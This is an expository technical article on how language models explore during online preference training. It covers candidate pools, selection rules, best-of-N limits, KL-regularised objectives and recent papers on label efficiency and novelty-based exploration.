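# Limits of exploration when a language model writes its own candidate responses

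## What does exploration mean when the model writes its own candidates?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on large amounts of text teaches it to continue almost any passage, but not reliably in the way its users want, so developers train it further on judgments of its answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a person (or sometimes another model) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many such choices shifts the language model towards responses that people prefer.

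Judgments take time and money to collect, and comparing two nearly identical responses provides very little information. Researchers have therefore borrowed an older idea from reinforcement learning called exploration, which means trying an action partly to learn from its outcome. An algorithm that recommends films can explore by working through a catalogue, but nobody can list all the possible responses to a prompt. In most current methods, the model being trained writes the candidates itself, so how far it explores depends heavily on what it was already likely to write.

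### One round of online preference training

Preference training starts from the base model, or reference policy, written π_ref. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole response y to a prompt x. The current policy π is the model at a given round, and it gives the response probability π(y|x). *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) treats the setting as a "contextual dueling bandit", in which a learner receives a context, proposes two actions, and observes only which one won.

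*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model in rounds at Google DeepMind. Each round uses 64 prompts. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, which form the candidate pool, and a selection rule picks two of them (the simplest rule picks at random). A judge then compares the two. In these experiments the judge was a simulator built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The algorithm uses the judge's choices to train a reward model, which scores a response to a given prompt, and uses the reward model to update the policy. If a response has a predicted 90 percent chance of beating its partner, the update pushes its probability up in proportion to 0.9 − 0.5. A likely loser's probability is pushed down. The training is called "online" because the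 updated policy writes the candidates for the next 64 prompts. Offline methods collect all their comparisons from the base model before training begins.

Scores become choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons that also serves to rank sports teams:

P(y beats y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))]

The chance that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give each response a 50 percent chance. A lead of two points gives the higher-scoring response an 88 percent chance, and a lead of one gives it 73 percent, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. A comparison between two poor responses is therefore evidence of how good they are relative to each other. It is evidence about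 a good response missing from the pool only as far as the reward model generalises.

Chasing the learned reward alone can pull a policy into text that scores well and reads badly. Most methods therefore charge the policy for moving away from the base model. They maximise a KL-regularised objective:

J_β(π) = expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree, and β controls how heavily the objective penalizes disagreement. The best policy under this objective multiplies each base probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose a single response earns reward 1, everything else earns 0, and the base model gives that response a probability of 0.0001. With β = 1, the best policy raises that probability to only 0.00027. With β = 0.1, it raises it to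 0.69. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) concentrate on small β in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* because only then can the trained policy move far enough from its base to write something new.

### Passive and optimistic exploration

The simplest way to get a pair is to sample two responses from the current policy and send them to the judge. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) calls this passive exploration, because the only source of variety is the policy's randomness. If a customer-service model answers a complaint with an apology 99 times in 100 and with a remedy once, only about one comparison in fifty will include the remedy, even if customers much prefer it.

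Xie and colleagues proved that this worry can come true for Online DPO, a widely used passive method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a problem with only two possible responses, where the base model rarely picks the better one, they showed that Online DPO can remain clearly suboptimal for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. They built this problem as a worst case, so we can infer little from the number about any particular language model. But the proof shows that sampling new responses from the current policy every round does not guarantee finding the better response.

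Optimistic exploration favours responses whose reward is uncertain and could be high. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 0.8, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 0.9, and response B has an estimate of 0.6, with a range of 0.2 to 1.0. An optimistic rule tries B because the upper end of its range is higher. If B's reward turns out to be low, its range narrows and the rule favours other responses. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) applies this principle by adding an uncertainty term to the estimated reward and computing the next policy from the sum. Estimating uncertainty separately for each response takes a lot of computation at the scale of a language model, so several methods instead add an exploratory bonus to the training objective. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) says this bonus is meant to raise the policy's probability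 on responses it has seldom sampled.

Information-seeking selection is similar, but it does not require either response to be promising. Asghari and colleagues attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to their reward model and selected the pair of responses for which the networks disagreed most about the winner. One of their prompts asked whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative in sentiment. Among sixteen responses, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A judge has to decide what the sentiment is to choose between the second pair, whereas the first pair differs only in wording.

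### Generation comes before selection

The informative pair was available only because the policy had written "Neutral" in at least one of its sixteen tries. A selection rule picks two responses from the pool the policy generates, so it can rank only what the policy has written. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) makes the same point by analogy with a reinforcement-learning agent, which observes rewards only for the actions it takes.

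Recent systems use elaborate rules to select among responses generated by plain sampling. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) samples 20 responses per prompt from the latest policy and calls this pool a "tractable approximation" to a search of the full response space. For the prompts that go to the judge, its rule draws one reward model at random from an ensemble and picks the response that model scores highest. It then adds the response whose comparison with the first produces the most disagreement in the ensemble. The rule chooses only among the 20 sampled responses, so refining it cannot improve how well they approximate the full space in that round.

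*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) studies training on a fixed set of responses drawn once from the base model, and finds that extra passes over the data cannot supply good responses that the draw missed. An exploratory bonus can explore somewhat more than a selection rule because it changes the policy, which changes the later candidate pools, but the first pool still comes from the base model.

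### How rare is too rare?

A language model usually gives every finite response a nonzero probability, even the responses people often say it "cannot produce". At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If the scores are finite, every token's probability is positive, and so is the product of these probabilities along a finite response. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point this out in *The Invisible Leash?* and add that many correct responses are still so improbable that a finite sample effectively never includes them.

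The literal claim can hold for a model together with a particular sampler. Asghari and colleagues drew each token from only the five most probable, which gives a response that needs the sixth a probability of exactly zero, however many samples they take. Without such truncation the practical limit is the sampling budget. If a suitable response has probability p on each independent draw, the chance of seeing at least one in N draws is

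1 − (1 − p)^N

| Probability per draw | Chance in 16 draws | Chance in 1,024 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 15% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 64% | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 9.7% | about 30,000 |

The p in this formula should be the total probability of all acceptable responses, not the probability of one exact string. Even if each token has probability 0.9, a specific 200-token response comes up less than once in a billion draws. Wu and colleagues therefore sum the probabilities of all correct responses to a question.

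The formula lets us define "what the model can write" as its effective support, the set of responses likely to appear at least once in a given number of samples, N. If "likely" means a 95 percent chance, a kind of response belongs to the effective support when p is at least 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For a pool of sixteen, the threshold is about 17 percent, so the pool reliably contains only what the model writes fairly often. For 8,192 samples, it falls to about 0.037 percent. Wu and colleagues use the same expression in reverse. If 8,192 samples contain no correct answer, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that p is below 0.037 percent.

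Training can still benefit from excellent responses that are too rare to find reliably for a single question. Suppose each of 200,000 prompts has one such response with probability 0.0001. A pool of sixteen would almost always miss it, but about 320 of the pools would contain one. If those responses share a recognisable quality, and the selection rule sends them to the judge, the reward model could learn that quality and the policy could carry it over to other prompts. This doesn't help with a proof idea that works for only one theorem, because the pools for other prompts can't supply it.

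### Coverage, labels and samples

Theorists usually express the reach of a base model through its coverage of a target policy, typically the best policy under the KL-regularised objective, π*_β. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the target policy's probability of a response and the base model's:

C_cov(π*_β) = sup over x, y of π*_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

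In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the target probability is 0.69 and the base probability is 0.0001, so the coefficient is roughly 6,900. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) informally describes the coefficient as the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a high reward by chance. A small coefficient means good coverage. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the coefficient is at most exp(R_max/β), which is about 22,000 in the example.

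Because the coefficient takes the largest ratio, a single prompt on which the base model almost never produces an optimal response determines its value for the whole collection. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead average over prompts the expected number of generations needed to see an optimal response. Suppose the base model produces an optimal response with probability 0.0001 on one prompt in a thousand and 0.5 on the rest. The average is then about 12 generations, although the hard prompt alone needs 10,000. Huang and colleagues also stress that during training the samples come from the changing policy, so good coverage at the start may not last.

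The number of labels (reward or preference judgments) used should be counted separately from the number of responses generated. In each round, Asghari and colleagues' online algorithm uses 64 comparisons. It generates 1,024 responses to fill the pools and another 1,024 on fresh prompts that only the reward model scores, or 32 responses per label. Singhal and colleagues likewise report their budget in comparisons by the judge, and use the reward-model ensemble to label the prompts on which its members mostly agree. Counting comparisons is sensible when people do the judging, but it leaves out the sampling needed to find rare responses. A response with probability 0.0001 may take 30,000 generations to find and a single comparison to reward. Foster and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that clever exploration can make the number of labels needed independent of coverage, but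 not the number of responses.

### A test for widening

A method can raise a model's scores without extending what the model can write. A claim that a change widens the space of responses requires evidence that, at an equal sampling budget, the change yields useful responses that well-tuned sampling from the base model misses, and that the trained policy can then produce them.

The budget has to be equal because drawing more samples finds more responses even when the model hasn't changed. The base model needs well-tuned sampling because almost anything looks new compared with the output of a sampler that always takes the most probable token. The responses have to be useful because noise can also be new. The trained policy has to produce them itself because a person could add an excellent answer to the pool without changing the model.

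Wu and colleagues carry out much of this comparison for tasks with checkable answers. They give the base model and the trained model the same questions, with the same number of samples and the same sampling settings, then sort the questions by whether both models, only the trained one, only the base one, or neither succeeds at least once. This shows gains and losses that can cancel out in the usual summary, pass@k, which is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model gains ten questions and loses ten others, pass@k stays the same.

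Whether training has widened the model's range depends on how many responses are sampled. If training raises a response's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1, the share of sixteen-response pools that contain it rises from 0.16 percent to 81 percent, but the base model would probably also have produced it in 30,000 samples. For open-ended writing, no checker exists, so a person or a model has to judge which of the new responses are good. A reward model may well misscore a response unlike anything in its training data.

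## How much can better selection achieve within a pool of samples?

A selection rule can show the judge only responses that the policy has generated, so there is a limit, provable in two lines, on what any rule can achieve in a single round.

### The N-fold limit

Suppose the policy draws N responses independently and produces some response y with probability p on each draw. A rule inspects all N and picks one. It can pick y only if at least one of the draws was y, so

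P(the rule picks y) ≤ P(y is in the pool) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ N · p

The last step holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. No rule can therefore make a response more than N times as probable as it was under the policy. This limit applies however the rule works, even if it knows the true reward of every response. It also applies to a class of responses, such as all correct proofs of a theorem, if p is the total probability of the class. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) relies on the same bound for selection rules that can depend on the samples in any way.

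Preference training picks a pair of responses, but the same limit applies because the pair can contain y only if the pool does. If each of the N samples has a small probability p of being y, a random pair contains y with probability about 2p, and the pool contains it with probability at most Np. Even the best selection rule can therefore include y in a comparison at most about N/2 times as often as random choice does, or eight times as often with sixteen candidates. Over 20,000 prompts, a response with probability 0.0001 would appear in about 4 random comparisons and at most about 32 well-chosen ones.

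The limit also gives the minimum pool size that selection needs to imitate a given target policy. In the earlier example, the target gives probability 0.69 to a response with base probability 0.0001, and selection alone needs nearly 12,000 draws to reach 0.69. Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951, comes close to this minimum. It accepts each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio between the target's probability and the base model's. Block and Polyanskiy's analysis implies that about 21,000 draws would reproduce the target exactly in 95 percent of attempts.

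All of this concerns one round of selection with a fixed policy. Training on the chosen responses changes the policy, and the increases can compound over many rounds.

### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the very best responses become N times as probable. If a response has a higher reward than a share u of the base model's draws, and there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies its probability by N · u^(N−1). With N = 16, the factor is 16 at the very top and about 0.0005 for a median response. Responses below roughly the 83rd percentile become less probable.

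The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-N returns. That average is ln N + (N − 1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u among the winners is −1/N. This gives the standard formula:

KL(best-of-N ‖ π_ref) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 the bound is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, so the typical returned response (averaging on a logarithmic scale) is at most about six times as probable as it was before selection. Several earlier papers gave the formula as an equality, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes. The bound is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the pool is unlikely to contain duplicates, as is usual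 for long text.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-N wins at most N/(N + 1) of its comparisons against the base model, which is 94 percent for N = 16. A policy can therefore win nearly 94 percent of the time and still produce a response of base probability 0.0001 less than 0.2 percent of the time. Win rates, the usual measure of success in preference training, are weak evidence of how often a policy produces rare responses.

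These figures also assume that the rule ranks responses by their true reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied what happens when the reward model makes errors. A larger pool then has more chances to include a poor response that the reward model overrates. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, even as the reward model's scores went on rising. They also proved a lower bound that applies to every method of choosing responses with a base model and a flawed reward model. In the worst case, the method falls short of a good comparison policy by at least

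¼ · √(C · ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses, and C is the ratio of the comparison policy's probability for a response to the base model's, averaged over the comparison policy's responses. With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.25 on a reward scale that may run only from 0 to 1. Drawing more samples doesn't remove this shortfall, but a more accurate reward model reduces it. The reward model's accuracy depends on which comparisons the judge has labelled.

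### Ten times fewer labels

Asghari and colleagues tried to learn more from each of those labels. They started with a Gemma model that had been trained on example answers but had not yet gone through RLHF. They took 200,000 training prompts from a collection used for post-training at Google DeepMind, covering writing, coding, summarisation, maths and other subjects, and collected one simulated comparison per prompt. To measure progress, they compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 other prompts, with both models always choosing the most probable token. The Gemini-based simulator gave the probability that a person would prefer the trained model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities over the prompts.

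Their rule for choosing a pair needs a reward model that represents its own uncertainty, which they call an epistemic neural network. A large network first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. One small network, or head, converts these numbers into the best estimate of the reward. Each of the 100 ensemble members gives another estimate by adding the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to the output of a trained one. The members' estimates differ at first because their fixed networks differ, and training brings the estimates closer together where the labels provide evidence about the reward. These additions increase the reward model's size by less than 5 percent.

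Sixteen candidates make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, each of the hundred ensemble members computes the Bradley–Terry probability that one response beats the other, and the rule picks the pair whose probabilities have the largest variance. If half the members give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and the judge's choice will show that many of them are wrong. If they all give 0.5, the variance is zero. The outcome is just as hard to predict, but all the members already rate the two responses as equally good, so there is little to learn from the judge's choice.

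With this rule and online updating, training on fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same win rate as offline training on 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier studies found two- to fivefold gains on narrower ranges of prompts.

The widely quoted thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted each algorithm's win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where a is the number of labels at which the curve passes through 50 percent and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. The fitted curves put the new algorithm at one million labels level with offline training at one billion. For the gain to grow from about 10 to 1,000 over that range, b has to be roughly twice as large for the new algorithm as for offline training, and it has to stay that way. One billion labels is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment, so a small bend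 in the offline curve would change the answer a great deal.

### Online updating and selection

The tenfold gain comes from two changes, only one of which is better selection. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that sends the judge two of the sixteen candidates at random. The full algorithm instead uses an ensemble to choose the pair by variance. They found no benefit from using the more elaborate reward head in the other algorithms, so the gap between the online version and the full algorithm measures the effect of selection fairly well.

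The online version did much better than offline training even with random pairs, and selection by variance improved it further. The tenfold figure compares the full algorithm with offline training, so it can't be credited to selection alone.

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to the signal that raises or lowers a response's probability. A response with a 40 percent chance of winning would normally receive a signal of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the nudge makes this slightly less negative. Part of the overall gain therefore comes from more stable training rather than from the selection of pairs for the judge.

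*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, an earlier paper from the same group, isolates selection more completely by keeping the language model fixed and training only the reward model on the labels. The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which picks each response in a pair with the probability that it is the best one, given current uncertainty. It needed far fewer comparisons than passive exploration to reach high performance. Because the language model was fixed, the savings came from learning faster which of its responses were good.

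Some selection rules do less well. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with actively selected ones in online DPO, using four models of up to seven billion parameters and judges ranging from a small classifier to the GPT-5 family. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and updating took about 20 times as long. It did help in one fragile case, when a two-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to be harmless. Some runs with random pairs collapsed and lost much of their accuracy on standard benchmarks, while runs with active selection kept theirs.

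Oh and colleagues suggest that samples from a strong current policy are already informative enough for random choice to do well. Their result doesn't directly contradict that of Asghari and colleagues, because the two groups used different selection rules. Oh and colleagues first selected the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. A large gap means that the model already predicts a clear winner, whereas Asghari and colleagues' variance rule selects pairs on which the ensemble's predictions conflict. Oh and colleagues tested no other active rule and no model above seven billion parameters.

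A weakness of the Google DeepMind result is that the same simulator supplied the training labels and judged the final win rates, so any quirk in its preferences would count as an improvement once the policy had learned it. Nobody has yet shown that the tenfold saving carries over to human judges.

### Responses that top-5 sampling excludes

Asghari and colleagues generated their candidates with top-5 sampling, a form of top-K truncation, which keeps the K most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. They chose K = 5 to add variety, since K = 1 would produce the same response sixteen times. But top-5 sampling excludes many responses that the model's full distribution could produce. If a response needs a token ranked sixth or lower, its probability is zero, so the N-fold limit is N × 0 = 0 and a pool of a million would be no more likely to contain it than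 a pool of sixteen.

People often use such tokens. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles, and checked at each position whether the sampler could have produced the writer's next token.

| Tokens kept at each step | Human-chosen tokens the sampler could not produce |
|---|---|
| 5 most probable | 25% |
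| 10 most probable | 18% |
| 20 most probable | 13% |
| 50 most probable | 8% |

The token a human writer chose usually ranks first or second in the model's predictions, but it can rank in the hundreds where many words would fit. A fixed cutoff by rank removes most of the options in those places. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that keeping every token above a minimum probability works better, because it keeps more tokens when the probability is spread over many of them. With a minimum of 0.0003, the sampler excluded only about 4 percent of human choices.

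Top-5 sampling may exclude a writer's exact wording but still allow a paraphrase, so it doesn't follow that a quarter of human ideas are out of reach. Exclusions may also cluster in a few passages, so the rate per token doesn't determine the rate per passage. None of the five models was the one that Asghari and colleagues trained. A token that truncation gives a probability of zero also may not stay excluded, because the cutoff follows the current policy's ranking. If training pushes down a token ranked fifth, the token below it can enter the top five and appear in a later pool.

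### Novelty measured from hidden states

Disagreement among reward estimates is one reason to choose a response. Another is that it differs from those already chosen. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measured this difference with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. They averaged the final layer's hidden states over a response, compressed the result to 512 numbers, and called the resulting vector h. The novelty of a new response, given the vectors h_1, …, h_m of those already chosen, is

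novelty(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ

The matrix Σ records which directions the chosen responses already cover, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant that keeps the formula well defined (Tuyls and colleagues used 1). Suppose vectors have two entries and the rule has chosen one response, with vector (1, 0). Another response with the same vector has novelty 0.5, and a response with vector (0, 1) has novelty 1. After ten responses with vector (1, 0), an eleventh would have novelty 0.09, but a response with vector (0, 1) would still have novelty 1. The rule starts from a random response and then repeatedly adds the most novel response left in the pool.

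Tuyls and colleagues tested the rule on maths and programming problems whose answers a program, the verifier, can check. For most problems they drew 6,400 responses from a fixed model and counted how many the verifier had to check, in the order chosen, to find a correct one. If c of the N responses in the pool are correct, random order takes (N + 1)/(c + 1) checks on average. With 7 correct responses among 6,400, that is about 800 checks. A good ordering could avoid nearly all of them, but no ordering can succeed if the pool contains no correct response.

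For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open 14-billion-parameter model, the rule made verification more than 50 percent more efficient on four of the five test sets. The gains were larger on harder questions. On the hardest arithmetic puzzles in one set, Phi-4 (a Microsoft model) needed about a third as many checks as with random order. The rule didn't help the weakest models, or made their results worse, probably because their hidden states are a poorer guide to which differences between responses matter. The rule also failed on pools sampled at high temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely. Tuyls and colleagues suspect this is because incoherent responses look novel but are no more likely to be correct.

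The rule reduces the number of checks but not the computation, since the model still has to write all 6,400 responses before the rule can choose among them. This is useful when checking is expensive. In a preliminary test with a model that generates protein sequences, the average number of checks fell from 240 to 7. Real checks would require laboratory work, but this test used computer predictions of whether a sequence would fold into a plausible structure, so the result has not yet been tested in a laboratory.

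Tuyls and colleagues also tried adding a novelty bonus to each token's score during generation, which changes what enters the pool. On 200 hard maths questions, this solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling when few samples were drawn per question, but more beyond roughly 500 to 650 samples. To limit the computation, they calculated the bonus only for tokens that remained after truncation to at most the 128 most probable, so it could make an unusual token more likely but couldn't restore an excluded one.

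### Adding novelty to the training reward

The same measure can also serve as an exploratory bonus in training, where it changes the model instead of just reordering a fixed pool. Tuyls and colleagues added it to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. In their groups of eight, each response received 1 point if correct and 0 if not, plus a small bonus for differing from the other seven. When all eight are correct, their scores differ only by the bonus, so training favours the less common solutions.

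The opposite case, in which all eight responses are wrong, matters more for discovery. Tuyls and colleagues gave no bonus in this case because they found that it hurt performance. Ordinary sampling therefore has to produce a correct answer to a prompt before the bonus can directly affect training on that prompt. If correct answers have probability 0.0001, a group of eight will include a correct answer less than 0.1 percent of the time. The bonus can still help indirectly, when what the model learns on other prompts makes correct answers to this one more likely.

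They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in this way and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The model trained with the bonus solved as large a share of the problems with 80 samples each as the model trained with standard GRPO did with 256. With many samples per problem, the standard GRPO model also solved fewer problems than the base model, a sign that it had concentrated on fewer kinds of solution, while the model trained with the bonus matched or beat the base model. AIME is a small test, and they used the same 30 problems to choose which version of each trained model to evaluate, but results on two larger sets of maths problems followed a similar pattern. On one of these sets, they also measured how probable the trained models' responses were under the base model. Responses from the model trained with the bonus tended to be less probable than the base model's own, while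 those from the standard GRPO model tended to be more probable.

This is better evidence of a wider range than any selection rule can provide, because the policy itself has changed. It still doesn't show that the model can now write solutions the base model could not. A lower probability under the base model may come from unusual wording rather than a new method. And if the base model fails a problem 256 times, its chance of success per sample could still be close to 1 percent, so it might solve the problem within a few thousand samples.

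The tenfold reduction in labels is even weaker evidence that the policy discovered new responses. Asghari and colleagues measured how quickly a policy's win rate rose when it gave its single most probable answer. A policy can raise its win rate a great deal by learning which of its existing responses people prefer and giving those more often. For many uses this is what developers want, and needing a tenth of the labels is a large practical gain. But a win rate doesn't show whether the policy also came to write good responses that its starting model would almost never have produced.

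## Which rare responses are worth finding if the trained model must stay near its base?

Under the KL-regularised objective that most preference training uses, a good response isn't always worth finding if the base model almost never writes it. When the response is rare enough, the KL penalty outweighs the reward. The best policy then gives the response almost no probability, and a policy that never writes it scores nearly as well.

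### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

J_β(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Writing r(y) as β · log exp(r(y)/β) moves the reward inside the logarithm:

J_β(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator would be a policy if it summed to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a policy:

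π*_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The objective then becomes

J_β(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*_β)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree, so π*_β is the single best policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula for π*_β with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as an exponential tilt of the base policy. By the last equation, any other policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*_β), which theorists call its regularised regret.

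The best policy multiplies the base probability of y by exp(r(y)/β)/Z. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the numerator is at most exp(R_max/β). Z is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so it is at least 1 too. Therefore

π*_β(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp(R_max/β)

Similar reasoning shows that the ratio never falls below exp(−R_max/β). A constant added to every reward cancels out of the formula, so R_max is really the gap between the best and worst rewards. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

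### When a rare response is worth finding

Suppose one response has base probability p and earns reward 1, and all others earn 0. The best policy gives it probability

p · exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

| β | Base probability | Probability under the best policy | Regularised regret if the policy never writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 18% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 0.2% | 0.0002 |
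| 0.05 | 0.00001 | over 99.9% | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000001 | 98% | 0.20 |

With β = 0.1, missing the one-in-ten-million response lowers the best achievable score, after the KL penalty, by only 0.0002 points, although the response has a reward of one point. With β = 0.05, the loss is a thousand times as large. A policy that always wrote the response would have a KL divergence of ln(10,000,000), or about 16.1, from the base model. The penalty would be 1.61 points at β = 0.1, more than the response's reward, but only 0.81 at β = 0.05.

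Whatever β is, it takes about 30 million draws from the base model to have a 95 percent chance of finding this response. β determines whether failing to find it counts as regret. The best policy puts about half of its probability on a response when p is close to exp(−1/β), which is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 1 in 485 million at β = 0.05. As before, p can be the total probability of a class of equally good responses.

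The quality of the model's usual responses also matters. If all the others earn 0.9 instead of 0, the rare response earns only 0.1 more than they do. At β = 0.1, the best policy then raises its probability from 0.00001 to 0.000027. A rare response is worth finding under this objective only if it is much better than what the model already writes.

### Why greedy sampling can learn

Because the best policy must stay within a fixed ratio of the base model, a learner can sometimes do without optimism, which means adding a bonus for uncertainty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, studied an algorithm with no such bonus. Each round, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the base model, and the judge compares them. It then fits a reward function to all comparisons so far and computes the best policy for that reward. "Greedy"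 here means using the fitted reward without a bonus. The policy still samples at random, unlike greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

Regret is the total shortfall in the regularised objective over T rounds. Greedy sampling under a KL penalty provably has regret that grows only with log T, whereas the best worst-case guarantee without the penalty grows in proportion to √T.

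The improvement comes partly from the objective being flat near its maximum. A small error in the estimated reward moves the policy slightly away from the best one, and the resulting loss is at most 1/β times the average squared error. An error of 0.1 contributes only 0.01 to that average. As comparisons accumulate, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, so the total loss after T comparisons grows at most roughly like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, or ln T.

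For rewards between 0 and 1, the fitted greedy policy and the true best policy each give every response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the base model's, so their probabilities are within a factor of exp(2/β) of each other. The algorithm can therefore keep collecting evidence about any response that the best policy often writes, because the greedy policy still has some chance of sampling it even if its estimated reward is too low. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a greedy learner can stop trying a good action after a few unlucky results and never return to it.

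This protection becomes very weak as β shrinks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bound is

Regret(T) ≤ (4/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · d · log(M · T/δ)

M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The eluder dimension, d, measures how many times a new comparison can still be surprising given the earlier ones. The factor in front of d is about 80 at β = 1 and about 53 billion at β = 0.1. A policy of this kind can't lose more than 2 points in a round, so at β = 0.1, even if d and the logarithm were only 1, the bound would exceed the largest possible total loss for the first 26 billion rounds. Wu, Yang and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward function can explain, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but their bound for these contains exp(9/β).

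They leave open whether the exponential factors are necessary or come from the method of proof. A simple example suggests that greedy sampling cannot avoid some exponential dependence on 1/β. In this example, a response has base probability exp(−1/β), the best policy would write it half the time, and its estimated reward starts at 0. Until the response appears, no comparison can correct the estimate, and the greedy policy samples it about as rarely as the base model does. With two draws per round, the expected wait is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 240 million at β = 0.05. Xie and colleagues' worst case for Online DPO also grows exponentially in 1/β, but more slowly.

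Learning from a fixed dataset has a related difficulty. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that, with enough data, the worst-case regret after n observations is at least proportional to C/(βn), where C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. If the data come from the base model, C can be as large as exp(1/β).

Wu, Yang and colleagues tested greedy sampling in simulations with six fixed actions, each described by five numbers, and values of β from 1 down to 1/3. They compared it with optimistic methods at β = 1, where its regret was slightly higher but grew at a similar rate. This supports the theorem in the setting it describes. The simulations don't test discovery, because a learner can try all six actions within a few rounds.

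### What optimism adds, and what it costs

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that optimism can remove the exponential dependence on 1/β when the learner chooses from a list of K responses and observes a noisy reward for its choice. The algorithm adds a bonus to each response's average reward, caps the total at 1, and computes the best policy for these optimistic estimates. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the response more often, and an untried response gets the maximum estimate of 1.

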